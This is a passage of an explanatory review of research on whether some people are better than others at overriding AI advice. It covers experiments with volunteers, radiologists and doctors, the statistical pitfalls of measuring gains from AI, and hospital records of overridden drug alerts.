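Confidence may also affect what people learn about the AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes experiments in which people adjusted their reliance to an AI's accuracy without being told the right answers. They could do this by checking the AI on cases where they were sure of their own answer. For example, a clerk who is certain that ten customers are adults will think poorly of an AI that classifies three of them as minors. But an overconfident clerk would count some of the AI's correct answers as errors, and would then have a second reason to override it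 too often.

### Is ability with AI a separate ability?

Riedl and Weidmann analyzed their 667 participants using item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardized tests. It uses people's right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each person's ability together. They estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Access to GPT-4o raised performance by an estimated 29 percentage points, and access to Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by an estimated 23. People with high solo ability still did best overall, while people with low solo ability gained most.

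The evidence that the two abilities are distinct is that a model with both predicts people's answers better than a model with only one. But with enough data, even two abilities that correlated at 0.9 could pass this test. An employer who measured solo skill would then already know most of what they could learn from a test with AI. Comparing how well the models fit doesn't measure how strongly the two abilities correlate, which an employer needs to know to select people.

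Participants also talked freely with the AI, so the ability to work with it covers more than overriding. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* describes this ability as a mixture of delegating, guiding the AI, questioning it and relying on it to the right degree, of which only the last directly concerns the decision to override.

The link between perspective-taking and ability with AI suggests that how well people ask the AI for help matters a lot. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's responses varied with how much people took its perspective from one moment to the next. At least part of the benefit therefore came from getting better answers from the AI, before anyone had to decide whether to accept them. This variation is also a reason to doubt that perspective-taking with AI is entirely a fixed trait.

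Some evidence suggests that the ability is more than a willingness to accept what the AI proposes. *Claims of emergence* separates the questions the AI could solve alone from those it could not. People improved on both kinds, and those who gained more on one tended to gain more on the other (correlation 0.80, plausible range 0.53 to 0.96). If people differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers, those who accepted most would gain on the questions the AI could solve and do poorly on the others.

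This makes a difference in thresholds unlikely to explain the results, but explanations other than better discrimination remain. Someone who explains problems clearly will get more useful help on both kinds of question. Many of the gains also came from learning from the AI rather than overriding it. On the hardest questions, people were wrong alone but right with AI in 31–38% of cases, compared with 17–19% on the easiest. To isolate skill at overriding, an experiment would have to show everyone the same AI answers, so that asking better questions could not help.

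### A test with fixed advice

In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026) gave 780 employed adults in Türkiye 24 workplace problems, such as choosing a supplier or planning inventory. Each problem came with evidence and an AI recommendation. The recommendations were the same for every participant and were wrong for half the problems. Participants made a first decision, evaluated the AI's advice and then made a final decision.

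The test was hard, and on average people made the right final decision on 11.4 of the 24 problems. They were right 53% of the time when the AI's advice was right and about 42% of the time when it was wrong. They were also overconfident by 14 points on average, and by 22 points when the AI gave wrong advice with high confidence.

Scores were consistent across the problems. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that normally runs from zero to one, was 0.88. Differences in threshold alone could not produce this, because a habit of accepting advice would raise a person's score on half of the problems and lower it on the other half. People who did well must have had something else in common, such as reasoning ability, knowledge of how workplaces operate, or skill at evaluating the AI's advice.

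Scores partly reflected reasoning ability. They correlated at 0.46 with a standard reasoning test and at 0.44 with a measure of attention, but only at 0.25 with self-reported AI literacy. They had practically no correlation with trust in AI, and very little with how often people used it. An employer could have predicted almost nothing about people's scores on this test from their enthusiasm about AI or their experience with it.

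Mizrak and colleagues also tested incremental validity, using participants' scores on a separate six-question test of workplace decisions. Background, experience with AI, cognitive tests and questionnaires about AI together explained about 9% of the variation in these scores. Adding the test with AI advice raised this to nearly 20%, a large improvement for a single test.

However, the improvement may have little to do with AI. The score counts correct final decisions, which also depend on how well people decide without AI. The researchers recorded people's first decisions but did not control for them when they calculated incremental validity. Skill at workplace decisions could therefore explain why the two tests agreed. Comparing people whose first decisions were equally accurate would be a much better test of whether some were better at overriding the AI.

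The six-question test was also a substitute for job performance, and participants took it in the same session. Mizrak and colleagues say that their findings about scenarios and group differences need replication before anyone uses the test for consequential decisions. They excluded 17 people for using outside AI to answer the questions, and any employer who tests applicants online should expect the same problem.

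### Being watched by a recruiter

*Barriers to AI Adoption* showed that scores can also depend on who is watching. For this field experiment, the economist David Almog hired 450 freelancers to sort blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". Workers first chose a category without the AI's help. The AI was right 85% of the time. If it recommended a different category, workers could keep their answer or switch.

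All the workers knew a recruiter would rate them, and that the ratings would help decide who got a second job at double the pay. A third knew the recruiter would see only their accuracy, while the rest knew the recruiter would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the recruiter would judge them on how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same help, so they had no official reason to avoid the AI.

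| | Recruiter sees accuracy only | Recruiter also sees reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched when the AI disagreed** | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| **Final accuracy** | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| **Workers who beat the AI's 85%** | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The accuracy of the workers' first answers did not change, so the loss came from their decisions about the AI. Almog compared this loss with the effect of overriding the AI at random. In a simulation, he reversed 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was private, regardless of whether the AI was right. This reduced their average gain from AI advice from 23.8 points to 20.4, close to the actual gain of 20.3 points among workers whose reliance was visible.

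The additional overrides were no better than random ones. That is slightly worse than expected if being watched had only lowered the workers' threshold for overriding, because they would then have started with the recommendations they doubted most, which should be wrong more often than the rest. Being watched may therefore have slightly impaired their judgment as well as making them more willing to override.

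The share of workers who beat the AI is also a poor measure of how many were skilled at working with it, because each worker saw only 50 images. If everyone in the private group had had the same 79.1% chance of being right on every image, about 15% of them would still have scored above 85% by luck. Much of the 24.7% could therefore be due to chance.

The workers were right to worry about how they looked. Almog later had some of them rate other workers' records and choose a partner, and based part of their pay on that partner's accuracy. These raters marked workers down slightly more for switching to the AI's answer three times than for giving one wrong answer. An employer who judged the same way would favor applicants who override often, even when they are less accurate. Telling the recruiter in advance that the workers had good track records did not change how the workers behaved.

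### Trust, personality and decision style

Personality questionnaires would be cheaper than any of these tests, and several predict how people use AI. Most of the results are about how often people consult or follow it.

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, asked 810 volunteers to classify ten statements about nutrition as facts or myths. Participants could choose whether to see an AI's verdict, which was wrong for four of the ten, and then whether to read its explanation. The researchers also measured "buckpassing", a tendency to leave decisions to other people. High scorers looked at the verdict for 33% of the statements and low scorers for 25%. Stronger buckpassers also spent less time on the explanations, while people who scored high on vigilance, a habit of gathering information carefully before deciding, spent more time on them.

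Despite these habits, accuracy did not differ significantly between decision styles. High buckpassers were right 68% of the time and low buckpassers 71%. Careful reading was apparently not enough to recognize the AI's mistakes. When people looked at a wrong verdict, they classified only 23% of the statements correctly, compared with 57% when they did not look. Part of this gap may have arisen because people looked when they were already unsure. But 49% of participants never overrode a verdict they saw.

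Age and personality also predict how readily people accept advice. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, an experiment on advice from AI, each additional year of age reduced the likelihood of following the advice by 0.36 percentage points. At that rate, a 60-year-old would be about 11 points less likely to follow it than a 30-year-old. People who were more open to experience or more confident in their first decision also followed the advice less. These results don't measure whether people rejected the right recommendations.

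Trust has a similar effect among professionals. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its answer when it was right and they were wrong. They were also less likely to keep their own right answer when the AI was wrong. A difference in threshold would produce both effects. The article reports that trust explained 24% of the variation in the first measure and 21% in the second, but its test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%. A trust questionnaire would therefore be a weak guide even to a dermatologist's threshold.

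In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that was wrong half of the time. Among people who believed that the guidance came from AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI had a lower d′, which here measures how well they told real faces from synthetic ones, not how well they told good guidance from bad. A greater readiness to accept the guidance could explain this result, because anyone who follows guidance that is wrong half of the time will become worse at judging faces.

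The same experiment shows how easily ordinary skill at the task can look like skill at overriding. Participants agreed with the guidance 76% of the time when it was right and 43% of the time when it was wrong. In an earlier experiment, people who saw no guidance were right about such faces 67% of the time. Someone who ignored the guidance and did equally well would agree with it 67% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong. Both pairs of figures imply a d′ of about 0.9 for overriding, so on average the participants agreed with the guidance more often than such a person would, but were no better at telling when it was wrong.

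Pearson and colleagues told some participants that the guidance came from people instead of AI, and those participants followed it about as often as the others did. This helps show whether overriding an AI differs from overriding a colleague for the average person, but not whether people who handle human advice well also handle AI advice well, because each participant received only one kind of guidance.

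Need for cognition, meaning how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, is another plausible predictor. *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search* (Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues, 2025) included it in an experiment in which people searched for a target with an AI's help. In much of this research, skilled people have more reason to override the AI than unskilled people do. This experiment avoided that problem by first measuring how well each person searched alone, then setting the AI's accuracy to match. The conference abstract gives no results.

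### Judging your own work with AI

Calibration may help people use AI, but people can be poorly calibrated while using it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports two experiments led by researchers at Aalto University in Finland. In the first, 246 people answered 20 LSAT logic questions with ChatGPT's help. They scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. A second experiment with 452 people confirmed the findings.

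When people answer such questions without AI, those who do badly usually overestimate themselves the most, but this pattern disappeared when people used AI. People with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, had expected them to judge it more accurately.

Most participants rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and they often just pasted in the question and accepted the answer. They may have had little basis for judging whether the answer was right, whereas someone who tries a problem first has at least some sense of how hard it is.

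The result gives employers a reason to be wary of using AI literacy questionnaires to choose overseers. It doesn't prove that AI-literate people override badly, because the researchers asked participants to judge their overall performance and did not score individual decisions to reject an answer. In the Turkish test, people who rated their AI literacy higher did slightly better. They could be slightly more accurate than others and still be much too sure of themselves.

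The finding also complicates the use of calibration tests. In Caplin and colleagues' experiment, people's calibration when judging photographs without AI advice predicted how much they gained from the advice. But that advice was a single percentage for a simple judgment. A chatbot that writes a fluent argument may disturb people's confidence much more, and a test taken without AI would not detect this.

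### Would the same people do well again?

These experiments provide little evidence on whether a person who overrides an AI well today would do so next month or with a different AI. Caplin et al. and Mizrak et al. each measured people in a single session. Riedl and Weidmann compared two models, but each participant worked with only one of them. The correlation of 0.80 between gains on different kinds of question is encouraging, but each person used the same AI for every kind.

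Almog's experiment nearly included a retest, because 135 workers accepted a second job sorting more images with the AI's help. But that job had only ten images, and an AI that is right 85% of the time would get one or two of them wrong, far too few to show whether the same workers were still good at catching its errors.

A high Cronbach's alpha also leaves open whether a test would rank people the same way a month later, because it measures only how closely scores on the test's problems correlate in one sitting. A participant who was tired, or had recently read about an embarrassing AI mistake, could answer all 24 problems in the Turkish test in the same unusual way, and the test would still look reliable.

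### What training changes

Calibration seems fairly easy to train. Caplin and colleagues cite several studies in which training improved it, some with sessions of less than an hour. In their own experiment, the gap in accuracy between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 points with it. They estimate that the gap with AI would shrink to 2.3 points if everyone were perfectly calibrated. An employer who trained everyone successfully would therefore have smaller differences left to select for. This assumes that calibration acquired through training helps as much as calibration people already had, which the experiment did not test.

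Feedback may improve the threshold without improving discrimination. Caplin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Haddara and Rahnev in which feedback on perceptual decisions reduced people's bias but did not change their sensitivity, the equivalent of discrimination. If the same is true of decisions about AI, feedback would teach people whether they override too often or too rarely, but not which outputs to override.

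That could still be valuable. With the best threshold, Overseer A in the earlier example would score about 1.3 points higher than the AI alone instead of three points lower. Such a change might explain why Berger and colleagues found slightly better results in studies that gave participants feedback. It would also mean that an employer should measure discrimination when hiring and adjust the threshold afterwards.

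The effect of practice with an AI's failures is similarly ambiguous. Skitka's trained students followed fewer wrong directives, but they may have become either better at recognizing bad advice or more suspicious of all advice. To distinguish the two, a training experiment also has to count how often people override correct advice.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes an AI literacy workshop for students who then used a language model in a science task. The workshop clearly changed how they used the model but had little effect on their self-reported knowledge and attitudes, which did not predict their behavior or performance in the task. An employer who judged such a course by a final questionnaire could easily conclude that it had failed.

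Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer, but this can backfire, as the conflicting experiments on first answers showed. Daniela da Silva Fernandes, one of the Aalto researchers, suggests that the AI could instead ask users to explain their reasoning further. This would force them to engage with the problem and might reveal that they understand it less well than they thought.

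## Experiments with radiologists and other diagnosticians

Most of the laboratory experiments tested volunteers on tasks they had never trained for. Radiologists and other doctors have expertise, so experiments with them are closer to the situation of an employer choosing among qualified people.

### The chest X-ray experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked professional radiologists to read the chest X-rays of 324 former patients. The radiologists estimated the probability that each patient had each of 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a fractured rib. In some readings they also saw the probabilities from an AI trained on about 224,000 X-rays. The AI used only the image, but in half of the readings the radiologists also had the patient's clinical history, including vital signs and laboratory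 results. The standard for comparison was the average of the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists.

Agarwal and colleagues studied how radiologists combine their own view with the AI's. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used the data to study individual differences. The full experiment grew to 227 radiologists, and Yu and colleagues analyzed 140 of them. Of these, 107 read 60 patients each, half with AI and half without. The other 33 read 60 patients four times, once for each combination of with or without AI and with or without the patient's history, leaving at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.

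The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, moved their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' standard. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and an ideal combination of their estimates with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

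Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI improved radiologists' assessments when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worsened them when its prediction was mid-scale. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the assessments of those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was there. An overseer with good discrimination would have ignored many of the uncertain predictions, which were easy to recognize because the screen showed the probability.

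Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, meaning the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

An ideal reader has *b* and *d* equal to one, and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to their own. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own and treated the two as independent, even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

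Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability of pneumonia at 60%, or odds of 1.5. The AI's prediction, taken alone, would multiply the odds by 4. But the prediction is based on the same shadow, so it should multiply the radiologist's odds by only 1.5, giving 2.25, or 69%. A radiologist who treats the two judgments as independent and gives the AI full weight gets odds of 6, or 86%. One who makes the same mistake but gives the AI half weight gets odds of 3, or 75%, which is closer to the right answer. Telling this second radiologist to trust the AI more would make the estimate worse.

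In this model, giving the AI too little weight cannot do harm by itself, because the radiologist still adjusts their assessment in the right direction. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Agarwal and his colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

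### Who gained from the AI

Yu and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' average, on a scale from 0 to 100. A radiologist who says 30% when the specialists say 10% has an error of 20 points. The gain from AI is the error without it minus the error with it.

Across all 15 findings, individual gains ranged from −1.295 to 1.440 points. These numbers are small partly because most findings did not appear in most X-rays, and radiologists easily agreed that they were absent. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, gains ranged from −8.9 to 5.6 points.

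The researchers then pulled extreme scores toward the average to allow for chance, and divided the radiologists at the median gain. The upper half gained 0.472 points on average and the lower half lost 0.357. Any group sorted by its own results will show a gap between its halves, so this gap of about 0.83 points is mainly useful as a benchmark for what an employer could have found with a perfect method of predicting who would gain.

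Selecting radiologists by professional background fell far short of this benchmark. Yu and colleagues tried to predict gains from years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools, fitting the prediction on half of the radiologists and testing it on the rest. Radiologists predicted to gain more gained 0.070 points, while those predicted to gain less gained 0.091. None of the three characteristics was a noticeably better predictor alone. A hospital that gave the AI only to senior staff, or only to people who had used AI before, would have had no better results than by choosing at random.

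Radiologists' solo skill predicted how accurate they were with AI. When Yu and colleagues grouped them into five bands by solo error, the most accurate band had an average error of 8.0 points with AI and the least accurate had 14.9. But solo skill did not reliably predict how much they gained from the AI. From the most to the least accurate band, average gains were −0.3, −0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4 points. The ordinary test of radiology is still the best one available to an employer who wants accurate readings, but it is a poor guide to whom the AI will help.

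### How luck can look like a gain

Yu and colleagues could easily have reached a different conclusion. Suppose two radiologists both have a true error of 10 points, with or without AI. Each reads a first set of cases alone. One is unlucky and has an error of 12, and the other is lucky and has an error of 8. Both then read with AI and have their usual error of 10, so the AI appears to have helped the first and hurt the second.

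| | Solo error, first set | Solo error, second set | Error with AI | Gain measured from the first set | Gain measured from the second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unlucky radiologist** | 12 | 10 | 10 | +2 | 0 |
| **Lucky radiologist** | 8 | 10 | 10 | −2 | 0 |

Both radiologists have returned to their usual level, so comparing their results with the first set alone makes the AI seem to help the weaker one and harm the stronger one. This is an example of regression to the mean. People with unusually good or bad scores tend to score closer to the average next time, because those scores were partly due to luck.

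The false pattern arises because the same luck enters the comparison twice. Bad luck raises the solo error, and it also raises the gain, which is the solo error minus the error with AI. If an analyst uses the same cases for both, the slope relating gain to solo error is

slope = [Cov(true gain, true solo error) + Var(luck)] / [Var(true solo error) + Var(luck)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two things vary together. If true gain has nothing to do with true skill, the covariance is zero, but the slope is still positive because of the luck in the numerator.

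Analysts can fix this by using some cases to measure solo skill and others to measure the gain. The luck in one set is then unrelated to the luck in the other, so it drops out of the numerator. It remains in the denominator, where it makes a real relationship look weaker than it is, but analysts can estimate this effect and correct for it.

Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' solo error and their gain from AI both on the same cases and on separate cases. With the same cases, each extra point of solo error seemed to bring 0.357 points of extra gain, a highly significant coefficient. The best and worst radiologists' solo errors differed by about 8 points, so their gains would differ by nearly 3 points, more than the entire range of individual gains. With separate cases, the coefficient was no longer distinguishable from zero.

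The same trap awaits an employer who tests applicants once without AI and once with it, then hires those who improved most.

Using separate cases removes the bias, but the gains are still noisy. A gain is usually less reliable than the two scores it comes from, because subtracting one from the other removes the skill they share and leaves the random error in both. If the tests with and without AI each have a reliability of 0.85, correlate at 0.75 and have equal spread, the reliability of the gain is only (0.85 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.40. An employer would need far more cases to rank applicants by gain than by accuracy.

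Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response to an AI directly, on cases that resemble the hospital's own patients. This is difficult partly because, in their data, the AI's accuracy made much more difference than anything the researchers knew about the radiologists. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points, and when it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by nearly 17. An overseer most needs to catch those large mistakes, but they account for only 371 readings, fewer than three per radiologist.

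### Calibration among radiologists

The calibration effect from the age-guessing experiment may also hold for radiologists. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, applied the same measure to all 227 of them, leaving out each patient in turn when measuring skill and calibration so that luck on that patient could not enter twice. Among radiologists of equal accuracy, each standard deviation of calibration added about 0.49 percentage points to the gain in accuracy. That is nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52 points, from 90.1% to 90.6%. (Accuracy here counts only whether an estimate was on the right side of 50%, which is why AI can raise it slightly without bringing the estimates closer to the standard on average.)

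Among radiologists with equally good calibration, the less accurate ones gained more. This qualifies the result from Yu and colleagues, since a relationship too weak to detect in 140 people may still exist. The calibration result is also fragile, because it was not significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists or with a finer measure that compares confidence and accuracy within ten bands. Martin is also an author of the age-guessing experiment, so replication by other researchers would be valuable.

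### Seeded errors in mammography

A seeded error is a known AI mistake that an experimenter places among ordinary cases to see whether people catch it. Seeding provides enough errors to study even when the AI rarely makes them, and it gives everyone the same ones to catch.

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, used this method in the experiment where experience helped so much. The radiologists first saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions, to make the supposed AI seem credible. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Moderately experienced readers rated 81.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. With wrong suggestions, they did only slightly better than the inexperienced readers and much worse than the very experienced ones.

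The differences within each group are more relevant to selection, because an employer can already see how experienced an applicant is. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the group sizes needed for a rough check. The table compares the actual spread of scores on the 12 wrong suggestions with the spread expected if everyone in a group had been equally likely to rate each image correctly.

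| | Readers | Correct despite a wrong suggestion | Actual standard deviation | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 19.8% | 14.0 points | 11.5 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 24.8% | 11.6 points | 12.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 45.5% | 9.1 points | 14.4 points |

Only the inexperienced readers varied more than chance would predict, and the excess was small. The expected figures are slightly too high because some images were probably harder than others, and real differences could go undetected in groups this small. Still, the experiment provides no good evidence that some radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than equally experienced colleagues.

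Even the difference between the groups may just reflect skill at reading images unaided. Every image came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the readers would have rated these 12 without one.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a later experiment that did include a solo round. Filippo Pesapane and his colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and then with AI and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced its recommendation. The rounds were at least a month apart. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, enough to make them wrong but still plausible.

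When the AI's advice came before the radiologists' own decisions, they followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations. When it came afterwards, they abandoned a correct first reading in 33.9% of such cases. The least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the altered recommendations that came first, and the most experienced followed 30.0%. Each group had only two radiologists, and the gap of seven readings out of 60 could be chance.

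The heatmaps made a larger difference. With them, the readers followed only 17.8% of the altered recommendations that came first. The least experienced followed 20.0%, which was better than the most experienced had done without heatmaps. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the heatmap round was always last. Visual explanations also do not always help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. But if an interface can make junior readers more resistant to errors than senior readers without it, an employer may get more from improving the interface than from selecting readers.

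### Doctors with faulty advice from language models

A language model can make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive by giving reasons for it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and for half of the doctors, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors.

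Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the faulty advice did no harm in the three cases without errors, the adjusted drop in reasoning scores in the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been larger among those who read the faulty advice.

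The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to faulty advice. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it. It also cannot identify the doctors who resisted best, because each doctor in the faulty-advice group met only three errors and the published results compare only the groups.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a language model's naturally occurring mistakes. They gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the model's answer and its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The model led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

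Doctors switched 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and kept their answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong. These rates imply a d′ of about 0.74 for overriding the model in disagreements. This is higher than the 0.43 from the ten pooled datasets, but the tasks were very different and these doctors had sources to check.

The doctors' judgments of those sources strongly predicted their decisions. They kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the model's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. Checking the sources therefore protected them only if they could recognize when a source did not support the answer. An employer could teach and test this skill separately, unlike a general sense of doubt.

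Of the 46 doctors, 37 became more accurate with the model, eight stayed the same and one became less accurate. Luck can explain these differences, even if no doctor was better at using AI than another. If every doctor had the same chance of correcting a wrong answer and the same chance of abandoning a right one on each question, we would expect about 37 to improve, six to stay the same and three to become less accurate. Chanda and colleagues recorded only 48 cases in which a doctor was right and the model wrong, about one per doctor.

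### The Swedish screening trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports results from a trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening program. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. This suggests that AI can help radiologists, although experiments with seeded errors can give the impression that they would be better off without it.

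*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, without a significant rise in false positives. It also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These results are compatible with those from the seeded errors because the AI in the experiments was wrong so often. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. At that rate, very experienced readers would rate about 71% of images correctly and inexperienced readers about 62%. If only 1% of suggestions were wrong and the readers behaved the same way, the figures would be about 82% and 79%. The gap in overall accuracy would shrink from about 9 percentage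 points to about 3 because both groups would see far fewer errors, even though neither would be better at catching them.

For the same reason, a team's good results are little evidence of its members' individual skill. The Swedish trial randomized women, not radiologists, and compared two complete screening procedures. A radiologist who accepted almost everything the AI proposed could have contributed as much to the improvement as one who caught its mistakes. Routine screening would also be a slow way to tell these radiologists apart. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year and 32 of the women have cancer. If the AI misses a tenth of the cancers, the radiologist gets about three chances a year to catch one.

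Human oversight also does not necessarily improve on a capable AI. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with a language model than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. But doctors using the model were not clearly better than the model alone.

### Skill, attention or response style

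Some of the spread between radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment is probably real, because it remained after Yu and colleagues adjusted for chance. But a radiologist could gain in that experiment without being good at deciding when to override the AI. Suppose the specialists put the probability of a finding at 10%, the AI estimates 20%, and two radiologists would each say 40% alone. A radiologist who always moves halfway toward the AI would say 30%, cutting their error from 30 points to 20, while one who always ignores it would gain nothing. Because this AI was better than most of the radiologists, always moving toward its estimate would usually reduce a radiologist's error, even if they had no idea when the AI was wrong.

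Radiologists differ greatly in how readily they accept an AI's output. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, found that some radiologists in a hospital system rejected half of the blood clots that an AI flagged in the lungs, while others accepted nearly all of them. These differences in response style amount to different override thresholds, and they could produce much of the spread in gains even if radiologists did not differ in discrimination.

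Attention is another candidate, and it can be examined with eye-tracking. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues recorded where ten readers from Britain's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, looked as they read mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, for cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

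They also looked slightly less carefully at these images, fixing their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. Changes of 4% to 6% seem too small to explain why detection fell by nearly half, although readers may have looked in the wrong places. More likely, many saw the suspicious area but were reassured because the AI had not flagged it.

The readers' decisions about healthy women support this explanation. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy breast, they correctly cleared the woman 39% of the time, compared with 21% when they read the same images alone. So with AI they called back fewer of the women whose cancer it had missed and fewer of those it had wrongly flagged, as they would if they had raised their threshold for calling women back. AuntMinnie doesn't report results for individual readers, so we can't tell whether some kept a better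 threshold than others.

The kind of error people catch also depends on the AI and the task. The mammography readers were good at dismissing false alarms but bad at noticing what the AI had missed. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists did better when the AI's probability was too low than when it was too high by the same amount. Someone who does very well on a test of false alarms might do poorly on a test of omissions, so an employer's test would need to include both.

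On this evidence, solo skill, response style and luck explain most of what these experiments found about individual doctors, and a separate skill at overriding is possible but unproven. The Milan study comes closest to a proper test because it measured how readers performed without the AI and gave each reader 60 seeded errors, enough to estimate their catch rate to within about 6 percentage points (one standard error). It would need many more than six readers, a count of their false overrides and a repeat on new cases to show whether people with equal solo skill differ consistently in how well they override.

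## Override records from hospitals, courts and hiring

Hospitals, courts and employers keep records of overrides in decisions about real patients, defendants and job applicants. Many of the people who made these decisions had used their system for years, and some had private information that an experiment would have withheld. Researchers who seed errors in an experiment know which outputs are wrong, but those who study ordinary records have to work this out afterwards, from a patient's chart or from what happened next.

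### How hospitals record and judge overridden alerts

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software often checks the order and warns of possible harm. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes one such system at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. It compared each new drug with the patient's current medicines, using about 5,000 drug interaction rules. For life-threatening combinations, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. For combinations likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason from a menu, such as that the patient had already tolerated both drugs. Milder alerts appeared without interrupting the order.

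Such alerts come from fixed rules instead of machine learning, but the doctor still has to decide whether to override them. Doctors can also have a lot of relevant information that the rules don't use. For example, a rule about two drugs doesn't account for whether a patient has safely taken both for years.

Some systems don't ask doctors to respond to alerts. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes one in a Seoul emergency department, where warnings appeared beneath the prescription. The researchers therefore inferred overrides from the orders. For example, they counted an override if a doctor ordered both drugs named in an interaction alert. The method agreed with clinicians' reading of a sample of records 95% of the time.

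To decide whether an override was justified, reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, agree on criteria and then read the patient's chart. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014), Cho, Slight and colleagues reviewed overrides of alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for people with weak kidneys. They checked six months of kidney tests, whether the patient had tolerated the drug before, and whether the prescriber had tried a substitute.

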